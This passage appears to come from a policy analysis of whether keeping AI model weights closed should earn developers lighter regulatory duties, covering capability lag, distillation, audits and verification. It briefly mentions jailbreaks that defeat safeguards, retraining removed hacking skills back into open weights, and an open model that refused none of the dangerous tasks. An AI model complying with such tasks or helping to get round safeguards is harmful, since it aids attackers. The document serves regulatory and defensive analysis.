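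Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hardware therefore mainly delays amateurs who want to avoid hosting companies, and barely slows professional gangs, who do the most damage.

### Different lags for different dangers

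CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model in general ability but a February 2026 model in hacking. Developers can also deliberately lengthen the lag in one field. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The published model still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside the company had verified the results. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skill back in.

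The evidence on biology is thinner. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks. The small gap is some reason to expect a short lag in biology too, but it comes from one evaluation of one model, and AISI's warning applies to inferring the biology lag from hacking results.

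### Too short to matter, or time to prepare?

The 32% figure supports the view that closed release is worth little. Over three years, the same four-month lag reduces misuse by only about 11%, because the open model is available for the other 32 months. On this view, a regulator that lightens a closed developer's duties makes a lasting concession in return for a few months' protection.

AISI sees those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

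Suppose defenders in the example need four months to fix half the flaws that misusers would exploit, whether or not the weights are public. If the developer publishes the weights at once, 333 misusers succeed before the fixes are ready and 333 afterwards, about 667 in all. If the model is closed and an equal open one arrives after four months, only 13 succeed before the fixes and 333 afterwards, about 347 in all, or 48% fewer. Closed release still prevents 320 successes, as before, but these are now almost half the total under immediate publication because they would have come before the flaws were fixed. This advantage would disappear if the developer of the best model published its weights on the first day, because attackers and defenders would start together.

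The main dispute is over whether a few defenders with a head start fix more than many defenders without one. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, which may be enough for a browser or an operating system, where one company writes the fix for everybody. But a hospital still has to install that fix, and if it has its own ageing patient database, nobody in the program may be checking it. A head start also helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes much longer than four months, while software companies can send out a fix in days. The head start is therefore a good argument for closing a model whose main danger is hacking, provided that defenders get the model early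 and use the time.

### Distillation and the length of the lag

Open models may catch up faster if their developers train them on closed models' answers, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that distillation is widely believed to be behind the large advances of Chinese labs, though several of them deny it. The Decoder reports that a US official accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic found thousands of fraudulent accounts, which shows that people attempt distillation on a large scale, but nobody has shown how much of any open model's ability came from it.

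If distillation matters, the lag depends partly on how well closed developers police their accounts. A model that only 20 vetted partners can use should be harder to copy than one with a public API, so tighter access could both turn away individual misusers and keep the capability scarce for longer. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware's nine-month projection assumes that such measures slow Chinese developers down. Distillation also complicates the argument from marginal risk. A closed developer may say that its model adds little risk because open models can already do the same things, but those models may have learned to do them from the developer's own products.

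### When credit for closed release runs out

A regulator that gives credit for closed release should expect the reason for that credit to weaken as open models catch up, which happens at different speeds for different dangers. For example, by June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, by CAISI's measure, so keeping hackers away from Opus 4.6 no longer denied them that capability. But GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of an older model in general ability. Opus 4.6's controls could still have been useful in other fields, if Anthropic could show this for each one.

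To know when credit should end, a regulator has to test each major open release for each danger, using private benchmarks where possible and with the model's refusals removed. A general index is a poor substitute. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.1 in about two months, but Moonshot had deliberately held back the model's hacking ability.

Regulators may not need to restore every duty on an older closed model when its credit ends. Once an open model can do the same harm, guarding the closed one prevents little, and the regulator would do better to examine the open model. The EU's code of practice already ends the duty to protect a model against theft when a more capable model's weights are public. The developer's next model may be ahead of open models again and could earn its own credit.

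The period should start when the first closed model showed the capability, even if only selected partners could use it. Counting from the public release of Fable 5 in June would add two months to a period that began with Mythos Preview in April. The regulator also has to review the credit at intervals shorter than the time open models take to catch up. If it grants relief for a year and open models catch up in four months, the developer keeps lighter duties for eight months after an equal open model has appeared.

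## Which obligations closed release could lighten

A credit for closed release has to reduce a specific duty, and keeping the weights private affects each duty differently. The table shows the seven main duties in existing rules and proposals for the most capable models, how closed release affects each one, and what a regulator could relax as a result.

| Duty | Effect of closed release | What a regulator could relax |
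|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Still needed | The test that assumes outsiders can retrain the model without limit |
| Published safety framework | More important | Nothing |
| Government access before release | Mistakes are easier to reverse | The wait before a small, vetted release |
| Protection of the weights | More important | Nothing |
| Monitoring in use | Possible only because the model is closed | Nothing |
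| Incident reporting | Easier, with better evidence | Nothing |
| Independent audit | More important | Nothing |

### The seven duties

Capability tests show how strong a closed model's controls need to be, so they have to stay. But developers can test against a less powerful attacker, because API customers can't freely retrain the weights. A developer that offers no fine-tuning could therefore postpone the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, though it would still have to finish that test before any other organisation received the weights. A developer that widens access in stages could also repeat shorter tests at each stage. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the EU code, lists user access among the factors that can determine when a developer runs these lighter tests.

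**Safety framework.** A safety framework describes how a company assesses and reduces risks across its models, so the company still needs one if it keeps a model closed. The framework matters more for a closed model because outsiders can't download the model and test its safeguards. Under the EU code, developers publish a summary of the framework where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards. They can fairly omit the exact phrases that trigger a filter, but not the share of test attacks the filter stops.

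The duty to give the government early access to a model has the best case for relief. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days for this before trusted partners get the model. A wait is valuable before a developer publishes weights, because nobody can take them back. A wait protects against less when the developer plans to give a hosted model to 20 firms, because it can close their accounts if government testers find something alarming on day 12. A regulator could therefore let a small release go ahead during the tests, accepting the risk that a dishonest partner or a thief misuses the model before the accounts are closed. The argument is much weaker for a public service, where thousands of misusers could collect answers on the first day.

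**Protection of the weights.** Better access controls increase the harm that stolen weights would add. In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, a closed model with good controls helps 40, so a leak would help the other 960. If the identity checks and the safeguards are both half as good, the model already helps 385, and a leak would help the other 615. A developer that deserves credit for its controls therefore has more reason to guard the weights. The EU code, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines the outside criminals that developers must plan for as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

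A developer that publishes a model's weights can monitor for misuse only from outside, for example by searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A company that hosts a model can also read requests, compare accounts and inspect the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the reduction in misuse that closed developers claim depends on this monitoring, so excusing them from it would remove the reason for regulating them more lightly.

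**Incident reporting.** The EU code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. It then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs and any failure of the safeguards, to the best of the developer's knowledge. If the hospital gang used a hosted model, the provider may be able to look up the gang's requests, provided it kept them. If the gang used downloaded weights, the developer may learn of the attack only from the news. Closed developers will therefore probably file more reports, and a regulator that treated a high count as a sign of danger would penalise the companies that look for misuse.

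**Independent audit.** An open model's safety depends mostly on work that the developer finishes before release, so one audit can cover much of it. A closed model's safety also depends on daily operations, such as checking users' identities and keeping filters running, so an auditor would need to return regularly. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU code's safety chapter, commits signatories to give outside evaluators free access, for testing, to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

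Both possible reliefs only postpone work. The retraining test becomes due when the weights leave the developer, and the government still finishes its review.

### Three ways to give credit

The simplest design puts closed models in a lower regulatory class, but this would usually drop requirements for weight protection and audits, which closed release makes more important. It would also leave the company's own use of the model unsupervised, unless another rule covered it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that external deployment, unlike internal deployment, produces signals that outsiders can observe. A regulator who counts customers might underestimate the use of a model with 20 outside users and 3,000 employees using it.

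A second design keeps the model in its class but lightens some of the duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states the general principle that obligations should be proportionate to risk. The EU code already applies this principle to some models, based on their capabilities and risks rather than how developers release them. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process, its developer can skip some steps, including giving outside evaluators free access and publishing a summary of the risk report. To qualify, the new model must score at most slightly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and its developer must not foresee materially different risks.

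If the older model stops being a valid comparison, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. That delay may be tolerable when a comparison becomes doubtful, but it would be far too long after a developer publishes weights.

Under a third design, every duty stays the same and access controls count as evidence that the developer has met the duty to reduce misuse. The EU already does this for models in its strictest class.

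Closed release could help a developer more by making a model permissible to sell than by postponing a test. Signatories to the code may put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Suppose a model's hacking help would be unacceptable if 1,000 misusers got it but acceptable if 40 did. A closed developer could then sell access to the model, but an open developer could not publish its weights.

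The designs also differ in what happens if the controls are much weaker than the developer claimed. If the controls put the model in a lower class, the developer may have no duty to find out. If the regulator only scaled some duties, the remaining monitoring and audits could reveal the problem. If the controls counted as evidence of compliance, the developer no longer meets its duty to reduce misuse, and the regulator can act without reclassifying the model. Counting controls as evidence is therefore the safest default. A regulator could add the two postponements for developers that meet strict conditions.

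### What a credit would have to require

To qualify for lighter obligations, a provider would need to describe every access tier in writing. Otherwise, a regulator might test the public version and never learn that a partner has a less restricted one. The EU code already calls for a description of each version on the market, including differences in safeguards and risks. The provider would also need to report the number of people in each tier, including those who come through resellers, and name every organisation that holds the weights. The description should identify customers whose conversations the provider doesn't retain and show which tiers allow fine-tuning.

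An auditor could measure how well a provider's identity checks work by sending 50 test applicants posing as misusers. If the provider turned away 30, the estimated rejection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a true rate of 30% for applicants like these, though professional criminals might get through more often than the testers. The auditor should also report how much work it took to break the safeguards in each tier and how often banned testers got back in. Someone other than the developer has to run these tests.

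Developers should give notice before they loosen a tier or make the weights public. This guards against changes as quick as Z.ai's with GLM-5.3. The EU code requires developers to update their risk report before a deliberate change reaches the market if the change would materially undermine their case for the model's safety. The notice period has to be longer than the tests it triggers. If those tests take 30 days, 60 days' notice leaves a month to act on a bad result. Tightening a filter shouldn't need notice, because that would give developers a reason to delay urgent fixes.

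**Return to full duties.** If a developer loosens access to a model, the full duties should apply automatically before the looser version becomes available, so that a slow regulator can't leave the credit for closed release in place by accident. After a leak, there is no time for a notice period, so the credit should end the same day. Publication or a leak should end the credit permanently for that model, but a developer that loosened one tier could regain it by tightening the tier and passing the tests again.

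Any credit for closed release should have an expiry date. Open models catch up at hacking in roughly four to seven months, so three months would be a safer term than a year. The developer should have to apply for renewal with new figures, and the credit should lapse if it doesn't. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the opposite default for the government's pre-release review of models, though it too puts the burden on the party that wants an exception. If the government's time runs out, the developer may go ahead unless officials invoke a defined legal power.

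These conditions cost money, and some developers would find that two postponements aren't worth a new set of tests every quarter. They could meet the full duties instead.

### Three invented models

Suppose three companies have equally capable models, all in the strict class because of the models' hacking ability. Company A sells its model only through an API, and anyone with an e-mail address and a payment card can sign up. Company B gives its model, with few safeguards, to 20 vetted security firms. Company C runs the same kind of public API as A but plans to publish the weights in six months.

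In the example of 1,000 would-be misusers a year, suppose A's sign-up stops nobody but its filters, refusals and bans stop 90%, so its model helps 100 misusers. Suppose also that five misusers get into B's model with stolen logins. C's model helps 50 misusers before publication and 500 in the following six months, or 550 in all.

| Design | Company A: open sign-up | Company B: 20 vetted firms | Company C: weights in six months |
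|---|---|---|---|
| Lower class | Drops duties for a model that helps 100 misusers | Drops theft protection for the version with the fewest safeguards | Light duties until publication, when the lost oversight matters most |
| Same class, some duties scaled | May postpone the retraining test | May postpone the retraining test and release during government review | May briefly postpone the retraining test |
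| Same duties, controls as evidence | Tested filters and bans count; a payment card counts for almost nothing | Vetting and account security count | Controls count until publication |

"Closed" is too broad a category to justify lighter regulation, as Company A's case shows. Nearly all of Company A's protection comes from safeguards, so a universal jailbreak would remove most of it. Company A should have to wait for the government's review like any other company offering a service to the public.

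B has the strongest case for lighter obligations, but its five misusers are probably professionals, and they have reached a version that refuses very little, so the number of people helped understates the damage. B should have to report every stolen login and prove that it can cut off one firm without cutting off the other 19. In June, Anthropic couldn't cut off users by nationality without also shutting out others.

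C can't use a postponement for long. With 60 days' notice, its credit ends about four months after launch, and it has to finish the retraining test before publication. The closed months are still useful, because C can study how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them. But account bans won't be evidence of safety once anyone can download the model. C will then need evidence that doesn't depend on hosting, such as test results showing that the model poses an acceptable risk even with its refusals removed. If C can't produce that evidence, it should keep the model closed.

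### Who would check the claims

The closest American proposal for verification is Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), though it doesn't propose lighter duties for closed models. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, both helps write the hacking tests and decides which models they cover. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to run the tests.

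The centres would check a model's hacking ability and perhaps whether its safeguards survive repeated jailbreak attempts. They would then report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA would still make the final decision.

The research centres can't depend on AI developers for income, which is an advantage over an auditor that the developer hires. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund the work, so the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the officials who make the decision. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated".

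Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access. A partner would need a specific function in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to guard its access, and a log of its use. Doing business with the developer would not be enough to qualify, and officials would recheck partners periodically. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria. Liu points to a 2021 government partnership on cyber defence that never published clear membership rules and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies.

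Published criteria would give a regulator a standard for checking a developer's vetting, which a credit would require. But the proposed tests cover only the model, so nobody would submit false applications to test the identity checks.

Capacity is another problem. Liu estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and cover about 15 to 30 evaluations. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had two models and renewed its credit every three months, the centres would have to run 48 evaluations a year before testing any open models.

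De Mooy's own proposal gives release mode a larger role in the government's review. She would use compute or capability only as a screen, and pair it with dangerous-capability tests, release mode, reach and incident reports. The review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, including "limited deployment", with written reasons. A developer could cite an official finding that its model was safe enough for a small group, but that finding shouldn't apply to a wider release.

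Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body certify access tiers than have developers assess themselves or regulators set thresholds. The body's reviewers would audit both the developer's stated purpose and its safety evidence. Toh and Jain would also like an international standards body to publish the criteria for each tier, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. This arrangement would suit a credit well, but no such body exists yet.

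The White House accord relies on companies' own arrangements. Besides hiring outside auditors, the signatories aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by Channel NewsAsia. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The EU code rules out anyone who depends financially on the developer, so whether these auditors would count as independent in Europe depends on their contracts. The Congressional Research Service found that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency and left out other frontier companies.

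For now, the EU's AI Office is best placed to verify a credit, since it can demand information and access to models. The executive order gives American federal officials no comparable power, and it rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Illinois could use its audit requirement if auditors tested account checks in addition to reading company policies. A regulator with few technical staff could start with the written list of tiers, because an auditor can compare it with the developer's billing and account records.
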